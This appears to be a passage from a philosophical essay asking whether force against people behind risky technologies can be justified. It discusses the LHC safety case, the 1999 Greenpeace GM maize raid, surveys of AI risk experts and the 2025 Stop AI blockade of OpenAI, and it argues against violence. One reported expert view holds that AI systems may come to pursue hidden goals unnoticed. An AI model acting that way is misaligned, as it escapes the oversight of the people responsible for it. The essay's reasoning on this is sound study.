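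A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety analysis for RHIC, an earlier American accelerator, which used about 30 steps to put the risk of a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would leave a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake in the analysis, which is far larger than the risk it estimated.

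The physicists' safety case for RHIC relied on a flawed argument. When the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe that. After correcting for this, they still put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

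Ord and colleagues assess the Large Hadron Collider by expected deaths, which are the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by its probability. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk from flawed safety arguments would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality contains a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they think nobody has justified so low a figure.

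Ord and colleagues give no argument for a higher figure either. If an engineer makes a mistake in proving that a bridge will stand, the bridge usually stands anyway, and very few physical events destroy planets. The 2008 review also makes several separate arguments for safety, so an error about black hole evaporation would leave the evidence from the stars intact. Ord and colleagues praise a paper on black holes that the review relies on for taking the same approach, because a second independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments fail together. They ask only for more work on the chance of error, by people from several disciplines.

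They argue that their reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They see no plausible way in which it could, so the world seems just as likely to end if you hold on to the pencil, and the two possibilities cancel out.

### Eighty expected deaths

Suppose that, allowing for errors, the collider had a one-in-100-million chance of killing everyone. The figure is invented. With eight billion people alive,

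1/100,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 expected deaths

Ord and colleagues hold that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, so this one would be at least as bad as 80 certain deaths. This calculation is a sensible way to decide whether to switch on a machine or how much to spend on checking it, but it causes problems when used to decide how much force is proportionate.

If saving five lives is enough to justify killing one person as the lesser evil, as many people think in the trolley case, then a man who could prevent 80 expected deaths by killing physicists to stop the collider could justifiably kill up to 16 of them. At the 20-to-one ratio from the case of the bombers and the villagers, he could kill up to four. He could kill more if he thought the physicists were liable, because each killing would then be weighed separately, as with the thousand killers. The Stanford Encyclopedia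 of Philosophy quotes this view from Frances Kamm. If preventing 80 expected deaths justified killing one liable physicist, it would justify killing every liable physicist.

Hardly anyone would accept this. In all but one in 100 million cases, the man would be killing people who threatened nobody. But the tiny probability cannot be the whole explanation. Engineers who build a busy motorway can expect at least 80 people to die on it over the decades, yet a stranger may not shoot them to keep it from opening. Expected deaths are a good reason for crash barriers and speed limits, but they do not by themselves show that anyone has lost a right or that killing that person would be the lesser evil.

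The test becomes more permissive as the stakes grow. Extinction would also prevent the lives of future generations. If ten trillion people would otherwise live, and we count each missing life as a death, the expected loss from the collider rises to 100,000 lives, and at five for one the man could kill 20,000 people. Only the number of future people we imagine has changed, not the physics. By this test, someone with no evidence of danger could justify almost any violence with a vivid story and a large enough number.

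Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a minute chance he means it seems to make handing it over worthwhile. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection to its principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we take it seriously. It answers partly that we should look at who is raising the concern, and partly that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. This is a fair defence of listening to warnings, as in the paper's example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA before the launch that killed its crew. Listening to them would have delayed a flight and injured nobody. The probability of disaster needed to justify postponing a launch can be much lower than the probability needed to justify attacking the people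 in charge of it.

### Other ways to weigh an unlikely disaster

Several other methods avoid the result about the physicists. The table shows whether, under each method, a defender may kill one person who works on a dangerous project at three levels of risk, assuming that the killing would remove the whole risk and that nothing milder would.

| Method | 1 in 100 million | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
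|---|---|---|---|
| Counting expected deaths | Yes (80 deaths) | Yes (80 million) | Yes (800 million) |
| Judging each possibility separately | No, if the stakes have a ceiling | Probably not | Unclear |
| Requiring the disaster to be more likely than not | No | No | No |
| Comparing people one at a time | No | No | No |
| Adding up only the risks that are serious enough | No | Depends where the line falls | Probably yes |

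Patrick Tomlin, a political philosopher, argues that defenders who are uncertain about the threat and their options should not simply compare expected harm with expected good. Suppose, for example, that a stranger lunges at a woman on a train, and there is a 99 per cent chance that he will pinch her and a 1 per cent chance that he will kill her. On average this is perhaps as bad as a broken arm, so the simple comparison would allow her to injure him moderately. But he will either pinch her or kill her, so he is most probably liable to almost nothing, and otherwise liable to death. It seems better to ask how badly her force would wrong him in each case, and then weight the answers by how likely each case is.

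This method limits how much higher stakes can increase a person's liability. Someone who is liable to death for threatening one life cannot become liable to much more by threatening eight billion, so a bigger catastrophe does not make up for a smaller chance that he is liable at all. If the chance that a physicist is liable is one in 100 million, killing him would almost certainly wrong him. If it is 10 per cent, killing him would still wrong him nine times in ten. But the method must also limit lesser-evil justifications. Otherwise the lives saved in the one unlikely situation can outweigh everything else, and the size of the catastrophe could again justify killing him despite the tiny chance. The method also requires a decision about how heavily to weigh the wrong of killing an innocent person, which is hard to make when the chance of liability is 10 per cent.

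In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar thinks that philosophers who believe in duties and rights have been slow to address risk, no doubt because the usual calculations look like reasoning that considers only results. He argues that the basic principles of decision theory should not put them off. If he is right, multiplying by probabilities is less of a problem than treating a violated right as one more unit of harm.

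A probability threshold would forbid defensive force against unlikely threats, however many lives are at stake. Criminal courts convict only when guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, and one might similarly forbid defensive force unless a threat is more likely than not. This protects the physicists but rules out too much. If one of six chambers is loaded, the woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate has only about a 17 per cent chance of killing her, so a witness could not use force to stop the woman with the gun. A threshold of 5 per cent would let the witness act, but it would forbid breaking someone's finger to prevent a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction.

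Lowering the threshold in proportion to the number of potential victims doesn't solve the problem, because for a large enough catastrophe it would fall to one in 100 million, and the man with the gun would again be permitted to shoot. Any fixed threshold also has trouble with risks spread over many acts. A million experiments, each with an independent one-in-100-million chance of disaster, carry a total risk of about 1 per cent, though none of them would come close to the threshold.

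Others would compare people one at a time instead of adding their claims together. The physicist would lose his life for certain so that each of the rest of us could avoid a 0.01-in-a-million risk of death. Most people take a bigger risk when they drive across town, and nobody could demand a stranger's death to escape it. If the risk were 1 per cent, each of us would have a stronger complaint, and breaking the physicist's finger might be fair, since many people would accept a broken finger to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. At 10 per cent, breaking his leg might be fair. But his death would always be worse than the risk any one of us faced.

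The method gives a believable answer about the collider, but it is hard to accept when the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, where 800 million expected deaths count for no more than one person's 10 per cent risk of death. It would also forbid turning the trolley, because the workman would lose as much as any one of the five. And it treats the collider the same as a factory whose pollution is certain to kill 80 people at random across the world, since each person's risk is one in 100 million in both cases. It would be odd to treat 80 certain deaths as no more serious than a short drive.

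A compromise is to add claims together only when each is serious enough compared with the claim on the other side. On this view, no number of headaches justifies killing somebody, but five lives may outweigh one. The Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften, a German research institute, describes a project in which Tomlin asks whether this idea, which philosophers developed for choices about whom to save, also helps with choices about whom to harm. If it does, a one-in-100-million risk of death would be too trivial to set against a life, however many people face it. A 10 per cent risk of death is serious, and eight billion such risks would surely outweigh one life.

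The compromise fails for risks near the line it draws. If the line is at 1 per cent, a risk just below it counts for nothing, while a risk just above it counts as 80 million expected deaths. The view also depends on judging people's claims before anyone knows what will happen. If the disaster did happen, everyone would die, and each death would be as serious as the physicist's. Someone who thinks that the deaths matter, and not the risks beforehand, will see no reason to leave those deaths out of the sum.

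None of these methods is satisfactory at all three probabilities. At one in 100 million they mostly agree, for quite different reasons, that the physicists are safe, and this agreement supports the verdict better than any single method could. At 1 and 10 per cent they conflict about serious harm, so a person who wants to use force cannot simply choose the method that permits it.

### Extinction as the greater evil

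The strongest argument for force does not depend on liability. Extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent all later generations from existing. Injuring one person, or even a hundred, would be a far smaller harm. So if force would prevent extinction, it is justified as the lesser evil, and the disputes about drivers and identical twins hardly matter.

Much of this is right. If killing one innocent person were certain to save humanity, and nothing else could, most people would think it permissible, and some would think it a duty. The harm prevented would be vastly greater than the harm done.

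The argument may justify more than its supporters would like, since it permits harming a physicist's daughter as readily as the physicist if that would make him stop. Anyone who would use it only against the people running a project is relying on liability, and has to show that those people are liable. The argument would also give somebody who believed that only advanced AI could save humanity from some future plague the same justification for attacking people who try to prevent such AI.

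Neither point refutes the argument, because someone might accept that even the daughter could not be spared if humanity really were at stake and nothing else would work. The weak step is the assumption that the force would prevent extinction. We know that it would in the imaginary case, but a real attacker knows at most that there is some chance of extinction and that he is about to hurt somebody. He still needs a reason to think that hurting that person would make extinction less likely.

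### Counting only the risk removed

A man who believes that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction may feel that he has 800 million lives on his side of the scale. He has that many only if his act would remove the whole risk. Let p0 be the probability of the catastrophe if he does nothing, p1 the probability if he acts, and N the number of people it would kill. The gain he may count is

expected lives saved = (p0 − p1) × N

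The same principle applies to war. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) notes that a war with little or no chance of success is disproportionate, because it causes too much destruction relative to its expected benefits. McMahan similarly measures a defence's effectiveness by how likely it is to avert a harm and how much of the harm it would avert.

The formula changes the result for the collider even on the crude test. Killing one physicist would hardly have stopped a project that twenty governments supported, so p1 would have been the same as p0 and the gain would have been zero, not 80. If the killing had delayed the first collisions by a month, each of eight billion people would at best have gained a one-in-100-million chance of living a month longer. That is a total of 80 months, or less than seven years of life, while the physicist might have lost forty years.

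An act can also make matters worse. Suppose that p0 is 10 per cent and that an attack has a 2 per cent chance of removing the risk entirely. Suppose it also has a 5 per cent chance of raising the risk to 15 per cent, and otherwise changes nothing. These figures are invented too. Then

p1 = (0.02 × 0) + (0.05 × 0.15) + (0.93 × 0.10) = 0.1005

(0.1000 − 0.1005) × 8,000,000,000 = −4,000,000

The attack would increase expected deaths by four million. If the chance of making things worse were 3 per cent instead of 5, it would reduce them by four million. The result depends on a difference of two percentage points in a guess about side effects, and nobody can guess so accurately. Before he acts, the attacker needs evidence about whether real attacks raise or lower the danger. The size of the catastrophe does not help his case, because it increases the expected harm from a mistake as well as the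 expected benefit from a success.

Ord and colleagues' formula applies to the would-be attacker as much as to CERN's physicists. His estimate of how much the attack would lower the risk assumes that his reasoning is sound. If there is an even chance that it is not, and if in that case the attack would raise the risk by as much as he hoped to lower it, the expected reduction in risk is zero. He also cannot easily ask anyone to check his reasoning while planning violence in secret, whereas CERN's reviewers published their argument for other physicists to criticise.

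The test of expected deaths is too crude even with the formula. An act that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save eight expected lives, and on this test that might be enough to justify killing somebody. A defender who has worked out his gain correctly must still show that it justifies the harm, and the difficulties with thresholds and with adding up small claims remain.

The attacker must also compare his act with the alternatives. McMahan suggests treating the less harmful option as the default, then asking whether the extra harm of the other option is proportionate to the extra protection it gives. Suppose that inspections by a regulator would lower a risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 6, and that an attack that kills one person would lower it to 5.9. Only the extra 0.1 points can count in favour of the attack, since inspections would achieve the other 4 without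 hurting anyone. The attacker would therefore be killing a person to reduce everyone else's chance of death by one in a thousand.

The same calculation gives much more support to peaceful measures. If outside experts had found and repaired a fault in the collider, lowering the risk from two in 100 million to one in 100 million, they would have saved 80 expected lives. That is far too little to justify killing a physicist, but it could easily justify delaying his results by a few months.

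## The destroyed field of modified maize: acting when experts disagree

In the early hours of 26 July 1999, 28 Greenpeace activists cut down part of a field of genetically modified maize on a farm at Lyng, in the English county of Norfolk. Lord Melchett, Greenpeace's executive director in Britain and a farmer himself, led them. Scientists disagreed about the dangers of such crops, and the activists acted on their own view. They injured nobody, so we cannot learn from the case when someone may injure a person. But anyone who considers using force against a disputed technology has to decide, as they did, how much the disagreement among experts should count against his own conviction.

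### The raid and the two trials

The field was one of a network of trials that the British government sponsored. According to The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal*, the government wanted to find out how wildlife would fare under the powerful weedkillers that the new crops could tolerate. Both English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds supported the trials because they thought the results might keep modified crops out of commercial farming in Britain for good. Greenpeace thought the risk that the trials themselves would contaminate the environment was too great. Both sides wanted to protect the countryside but disagreed about whether it was more dangerous to test the crops or to leave them untested.

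Prosecutors charged the activists with theft and criminal damage. The activists had planned to bag up the maize and return it to Aventis, the chemical company that owned it. In April 2000 a jury acquitted all 28 of theft but could not agree on the charge of criminal damage. A second jury acquitted them of that charge on 20 September.

The activists admitted taking part in the raid but claimed a "lawful excuse". Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, people may damage property to protect other property if they believe that it needs immediate protection and that their way of protecting it is reasonable. These beliefs must be honest but need not be justified. According to IATP, the activists argued that they believed nearby organic crops needed protection.

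Greenpeace (2000) welcomed the verdict as a complete vindication of its campaign. The president of the National Farmers' Union called it "perverse", according to Farmers Weekly's *Farm leader's fury at GM trial verdict* (2000), and the farmer, William Brigham, said that the raid had frightened his family and that the bullies had won. But the verdict did not establish that the maize was dangerous. A juror who thought it harmless could still vote to acquit if he thought the activists might sincerely believe otherwise. The verdict also did not make such raids legal. In Farmers Weekly's *GM acquittal 'sets no precedent'* (2000), a lawyer said that another jury could decide a similar case differently. The same defence succeeded in 2008, when a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had tried to shut down a coal-fired power station and argued that this would prevent greater damage to other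 property (Ecolex, *The Kingsnorth Six Trial*).

The law here uses a third sense of "permissible", besides the fact-relative and evidence-relative ones. An act is permissible in the belief-relative sense if it would be permissible were the agent's beliefs true. This may be a fair test of whether to punish someone who damages a crop, since people who act on sincere mistakes are usually less blameworthy than vandals. But it is a poor test of whether someone may hurt a person, because a man sincerely convinced that his neighbour was about to end the world would pass it, however foolish his reasons. The excuse in the 1971 Act covers only damage to property, so it would not excuse him for hurting his neighbour.

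### What scientists found later

The trials continued despite the raid, and their results came out in 2003. Fields of modified beet and oilseed rape contained fewer of the weeds and seeds that wildlife feeds on than conventional fields did, while fields of modified maize, the crop Greenpeace had cut down, contained more. The trials had produced the kind of evidence English Nature had hoped for on beet and rape, and the government then opposed growing those two modified crops commercially.

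In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of modified crops that drew on almost 900 publications. The committee found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were riskier for human health than foods from conventionally bred ones, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. It described the spread of weedkiller-resistant weeds as a major problem for farmers. Greenpeace had worried most about the movement of genes. The committee reported that genes had passed from modified crops to wild relatives, but that nobody had shown any resulting environmental harm.

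These findings count against the larger fears about modified crops, but they don't refute everything the activists believed. Wind carries maize pollen, and an organic farmer might lose customers over traces of modified maize that harm nobody. The findings also came too late to affect what anyone should have done in 1999. A person can act reasonably on evidence that later turns out to be misleading, and similar fears about another technology may be justified. But the activists knew in 1999 that scientists disagreed and that the field was part of an attempt to reduce the disagreement. If they had destroyed enough of the trials, nobody would have learned what the crops did to wildlife.

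### Acting without knowing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a growing number of philosophers ask what defenders should do when they are uncertain of the facts. Their answers depend on how strong the evidence must be.

Robert Nozick proposed a strict rule in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If an act would violate a person's rights unless a certain condition held, no one may do it without knowing that the condition holds. Punishing a man violates his rights unless he is guilty, so no one may punish him without knowing that he is guilty, even if he is. Likewise, injuring a developer would violate his rights unless he was liable to the injury or it was the lesser evil. When experts disagree about whether his work is dangerous, an outsider who picks the right side still does not know that it is right, just as a student who guesses the correct answer in an exam does not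 know it.

The rule seems too strict for ordinary self-defence. The woman facing the envious attacker may not know that his weapon works. Nozick also gives a weaker version, which requires a person to have checked the condition from the best position he could feasibly be in. A victim with two seconds to act can do no better than trust her eyes. Someone who worries about a new technology may have years to read the studies, question the researchers and wait for further results. If he destroys an experiment that might have answered his question, he puts himself in a worse position to know.

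Helen Frowe's *A Practical Account of Self-Defence* (2010) permits more defensive force. Frowe argues that a theory of self-defence must guide people deciding what to do, who can act only on what they have reason to believe. So Frowe allows force against someone who only appears to be a killer, as long as the defender reasonably believes that he will otherwise kill her and that she is innocent. Frowe also distinguishes what the defender may do from what the other person is liable to, so the innocent twin in the Mistake case is not liable to be shot even if the homeowner may shoot him.

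Frowe's view may not help a person who sides with a worried minority of experts. Someone who has studied a question carefully can reasonably disagree with most specialists and believe that a technology is dangerous, but that is different from reasonably believing that a particular person will kill unless someone stops him. A man who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe believes that it probably won't happen.

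Renée Jørgensen (formerly Bolinger) relies on social norms about signals. Such a norm can be fair when nearly everybody recognises the signal and can easily avoid giving it, as with pointing a realistic gun at a stranger. No such norm treats growing an experimental crop or working for an AI company as a sign of attack, and disagreement among experts makes it hard for one to develop, because many people see nothing threatening in the work. A norm adopted only by a worried minority would put all the risk of its mistakes on people who had never accepted it and might not know it existed.

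Bas van der Vossen's *Uncertain Rights against Defense* (2016) examines how uncertainty affects the rights of the person a defender would harm. One possibility is that these rights weaken as the evidence against him grows. This is hard to accept where experts disagree, because a developer would then lose some of his right not to be injured whenever a respected scientist published an alarming paper, even if the scientist was wrong. Alternatively, he keeps the whole right unless he really poses an unjust threat, and the evidence affects only how far we can excuse someone who attacks him by mistake. This second view seems more plausible, although it gives less help to a defender who has to decide now.

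In *Law and Morality at War* (2017), Adil Haque argues that a soldier must be reasonably certain that someone is a legitimate target before intentionally killing him. A soldier can sometimes meet this standard by watching what a person does. It is much harder to meet when the danger depends on how an unfinished machine will behave in a few years' time, and the people who study such machines disagree. A defender who follows Haque's standard might become certain only when it is too late to prevent a catastrophe. This is a serious problem if intentional injury is the only way to prevent the catastrophe, but it matters much less if people can take milder measures on weaker evidence.

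On all these views, disagreement makes it harder to justify hurting somebody, though the danger may still be real. If one group of competent experts thinks a disaster is nearly certain and another thinks it is nearly impossible, an outsider who cannot tell which group is right should usually estimate a probability somewhere in between. He then has good reason to want precautions, but too little reason to be sure that any particular person must be stopped by force.

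### The unilateralist's curse

A person who feels sure should also consider how many other people could have acted and did not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any one member can do something that affects everybody. All the members want what is best, but each may misjudge what that is. If each acts on his own judgement, the person who overestimates the benefits most will decide for all of them. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly decides to act and *N* is the number of people who could act, the chance that at least one of them does so is

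1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that 100 people are considering whether to use force against a project, that force would in fact be wrong, and that each has only a 1 per cent chance of concluding otherwise. The chance that all 100 judge correctly is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. So

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of these careful, well-meaning people will attack. With 1,000 people, an attack is almost certain. To keep the chance down to 1 per cent among 100 people, each could be wrong no more than about once in 10,000 times.

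The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. But many of them may read the same websites and talk to the same friends. This lowers the chance that anybody goes wrong, but when one person does, several others may go wrong with him. If they then encourage one another, each may mistake the others' agreement for an independent check on his own reasoning.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not, and the animals went on to ruin large areas of farmland. The same problem arises when any one person can spoil a project, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. A crop trial is such a project, because it can continue only if everyone able to destroy it leaves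 it alone. The person most alarmed by the trial therefore decides whether it continues, even though he may also be the person who has most overestimated the danger.

Someone in this position can correct for the problem even if he cannot talk to the others. He should assume that he is the most alarmed of them and ask how dangerous the project probably is if so. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large an estimated benefit should be before anyone acts, using a simple model in which people's estimates are typically off by about 1 unit. If only one person can act, he should do so whenever he estimates the benefit to be above zero. If four people can act, each should wait until his estimate reaches about 1. The same reasoning applies to the 100 people considering force. If force were warranted and even one careful person in five could see this, about 20 of them would agree. A man who finds that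 the other 99 have decided against it should suspect that he is the one who is wrong.

People can also avoid the curse by sharing information or by accepting a common procedure. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. They add that it may be fairer to include everyone the decision would affect, not just the people able to act. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Under such a rule, an opponent of a technology can keep arguing that everyone else is wrong without attacking anybody.

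Critics answer that humanity owes much of its progress to people who did not conform. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on an internet forum, makes this argument and claims that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history is against them. Bostrom and colleagues concede only that it is not at all clear that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They suggest that people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg.

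The criticism is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything. Ellsberg gave people information that they could examine and dispute, and a scientist who defies her profession usually does so by publishing, so others can correct her if she is wrong. But a person who kills or maims someone cannot correct his mistake, and Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is worse for irreversible acts. We can therefore reject most demands for conformity in science and politics and still hold that nobody should injure others based on a judgement that almost everyone else rejects.

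### How far AI experts disagree

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could change their own, a procedure called the Delphi method. Each expert rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

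Assuming that governments and companies would take no further precautions, the experts gave, on average, a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people or design weapons. They gave 21 per cent for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks, and more than 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. When they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions instead, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 per cent.

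None of these numbers is the chance that AI will kill a million people, because a large enough financial loss also counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts "diverge sharply" about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. The study's confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, measures the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the spread of its members' answers. If half of them had answered 1 per cent and half 42 per cent, the average would still have been 21.5. One panellist argued that AI systems might come to pursue goals of their own without anyone noticing, which made a catastrophe "quite likely" unless people took precautions. Another expected many narrow systems to do smaller kinds of damage. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher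 probabilities of extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasts.

Other surveys have found similar disagreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at about 0.4 per cent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues describe a larger survey from late 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

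When Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked other respondents how likely humans were to lose control of advanced AI with the same result, the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that result, so the second outcome cannot be more likely than the first. Since rewording the question can double the answer, the figures are better evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

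Even with a precise figure, a would-be attacker would not know whether a particular company's system would cause a catastrophe, or whether injuring anyone would prevent it. None of these surveys covered either question. Saeri and colleagues did ask who was responsible for addressing the risks, and the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments some of the highest ratings. But "responsible" there meant having the duty and the ability to reduce a risk as well as helping to cause it. The claim that governments and developers ought to act does not imply that they are liable to attack if they don't.

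### Disagreement and the developer

A critic may reply that disagreement does not permit developers to proceed either. If an opponent of AI must know that a developer is dangerous before harming him, it seems unfair that a developer may risk millions of lives without knowing that his system is safe.

The critic is right about developers. Releasing a system that would kill people violates their rights, so on Nozick's rule a developer may not release a system unless he knows it is safe. On the weaker version, he must at least have checked from the best position he could feasibly be in, and he can usually test his own system far better than an outsider can. He still has to test it even if some respected scientists think the risk is negligible, and no one may attack him just because others think it is enormous.

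It does not follow that his opponent may use violence, since two people can both lack permission to do what they want. If a man burns rubbish beside your house without checking the wind, you may call the fire brigade or ask a court to stop him, but you may not break his legs for his carelessness. Nozick allows anyone to punish people who break his rule, but only if the punisher has personally checked, from the best feasible position, that they broke it. An outsider who has seen only a company's public statements has not done this. So even if a reckless developer is behaving worse than the man who wants to attack him, that man still needs adequate evidence.

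The standard is higher for intentional injury partly because mistakes are harder to correct. If a regulator delays a safe system, its developer loses money and some people wait longer for something useful. This can be a serious loss, particularly if the system would have helped sick people. But the developer can appeal, the regulator can change its mind, and a government can compensate him. If a man cripples a developer whose system was safe, the developer will not regain the use of his legs.

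The rights at stake also differ. Nozick's rule applies only to acts that would violate somebody's rights unless a certain condition held. Injuring a person is such an act, but inspecting a laboratory under a public law or requiring tests before a product goes on sale usually is not, since nobody has a right to sell whatever he likes without a safety check. Nozick, who gave property great weight, might see more violations in such laws than most people would. Still, governments routinely keep new medicines off the market until their makers have shown them to be safe and effective, and hardly anyone thinks a government must first prove a medicine poisonous. The experts' disagreement is a good reason to require tests, because it shows that the question is open.

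Saeri and colleagues say that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would probably require precautions by law. Even a 1 per cent chance would justify inspections and a delay while outsiders examined a system. Their study did not investigate which precautions would work, so it cannot show that any particular law would do more good than harm. But lawmakers who choose badly can amend the law when better evidence arrives.

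The unilateralist's curse supports rules for developers too. Suppose that 20 companies could each release a certain kind of system, that releasing it would be a disaster, and that each company has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. Then

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If 20 companies decide independently whether to release a harmful product, and each is right 19 times in 20, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one releases it. The other companies' restraint would not prevent the harm, so a rule has to bind all of them. National laws may not be enough either, because the most optimistic government would then decide for the world. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which scientists agreed among themselves. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists, unsure whether it was safe to combine DNA from different organisms, stopped the research until they could discuss the dangers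 together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

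## The blockade of OpenAI's offices: necessity while lawful means remain

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI, a small group that demands a permanent international ban on developing AI, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. They injured nobody. One of them, the retired engineering teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, planned to use the defence of necessity, telling a jury that she had broken the law to prevent something much worse. This defence is close to the philosophers' necessity condition, under which force is wrong, even against a liable developer, while a better means remains open.

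### The trial

Stop AI had blocked OpenAI before. When it announced an earlier trial over protests in September and October 2024, it promised to argue that its members were justified because "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police officers told the protesters in February 2025 that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chains.

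Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer would plead necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify, but that the court had quashed the subpoena. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer said that the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free-speech grounds. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve half, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from the offices.

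Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, testified for her, so the jury probably heard some evidence about the danger. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), the jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear which part of her argument failed.

### Six things to prove

California judges use a standard instruction to explain the defence to juries. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), a defendant must prove that each of these is more likely true than not:

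1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. What she did created no greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that it was necessary.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

A protester easily meets the last condition, though an engineer who sabotaged a dangerous system he had helped build might not. The fourth is harder to meet than it looks. Someone who goes to jail for her cause presumably believes that AI is dangerous, but the condition also requires her to have believed that blocking this door on this day was necessary to prevent the harm.

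The first condition excludes many fears about the future because, under the Judicial Council's notes, the threatened harm must be in the immediate future. A defendant might answer that the evil is the risk itself, which people are already bearing, as the sleeping housemate does while the gun is at her head. That seems to fit a reckless experiment under way, but it is a strained description of an ordinary Saturday at an office where, as far as anyone knew, nothing unusual was about to happen.

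Whether the blockade meets the third condition depends on how much danger it averted. Chaining a door creates a slight risk of trapping people in a fire, and even that risk would be too great if the blockade averted no danger.

Protesters usually have most trouble with the second condition. In the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pettway CA3*, the defendant cited a rule that excuses a crime if the peril is imminent and there is no time to go to the authorities, or if going to them "would be futile". A lawful alternative must also be adequate to defeat the defence. The Judicial Council's notes describe a homeless man cited by police for sleeping in a park. An appeal court held in 1998 that a jury should have considered necessity because he could not afford anywhere lawful to sleep. Sleeping in the park solved his problem that night, which petitioning the city would not have done.

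Kaufmyn had more options. She could have warned people nearly as well from the pavement as from the doorway. Protesting on the pavement would not have stopped OpenAI's work, but blocking the doorway would not have stopped it for long either.

A sincere protester who cannot prove necessity may still have a narrower defence. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes an activist who was told by a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was lawful. The court rejected his necessity defence but held that he could argue an honest mistake of law. Such a mistake can show that a defendant lacked the intent required for certain crimes, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, but it does not justify the trespass.

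### A tax office, some pipelines and an airport

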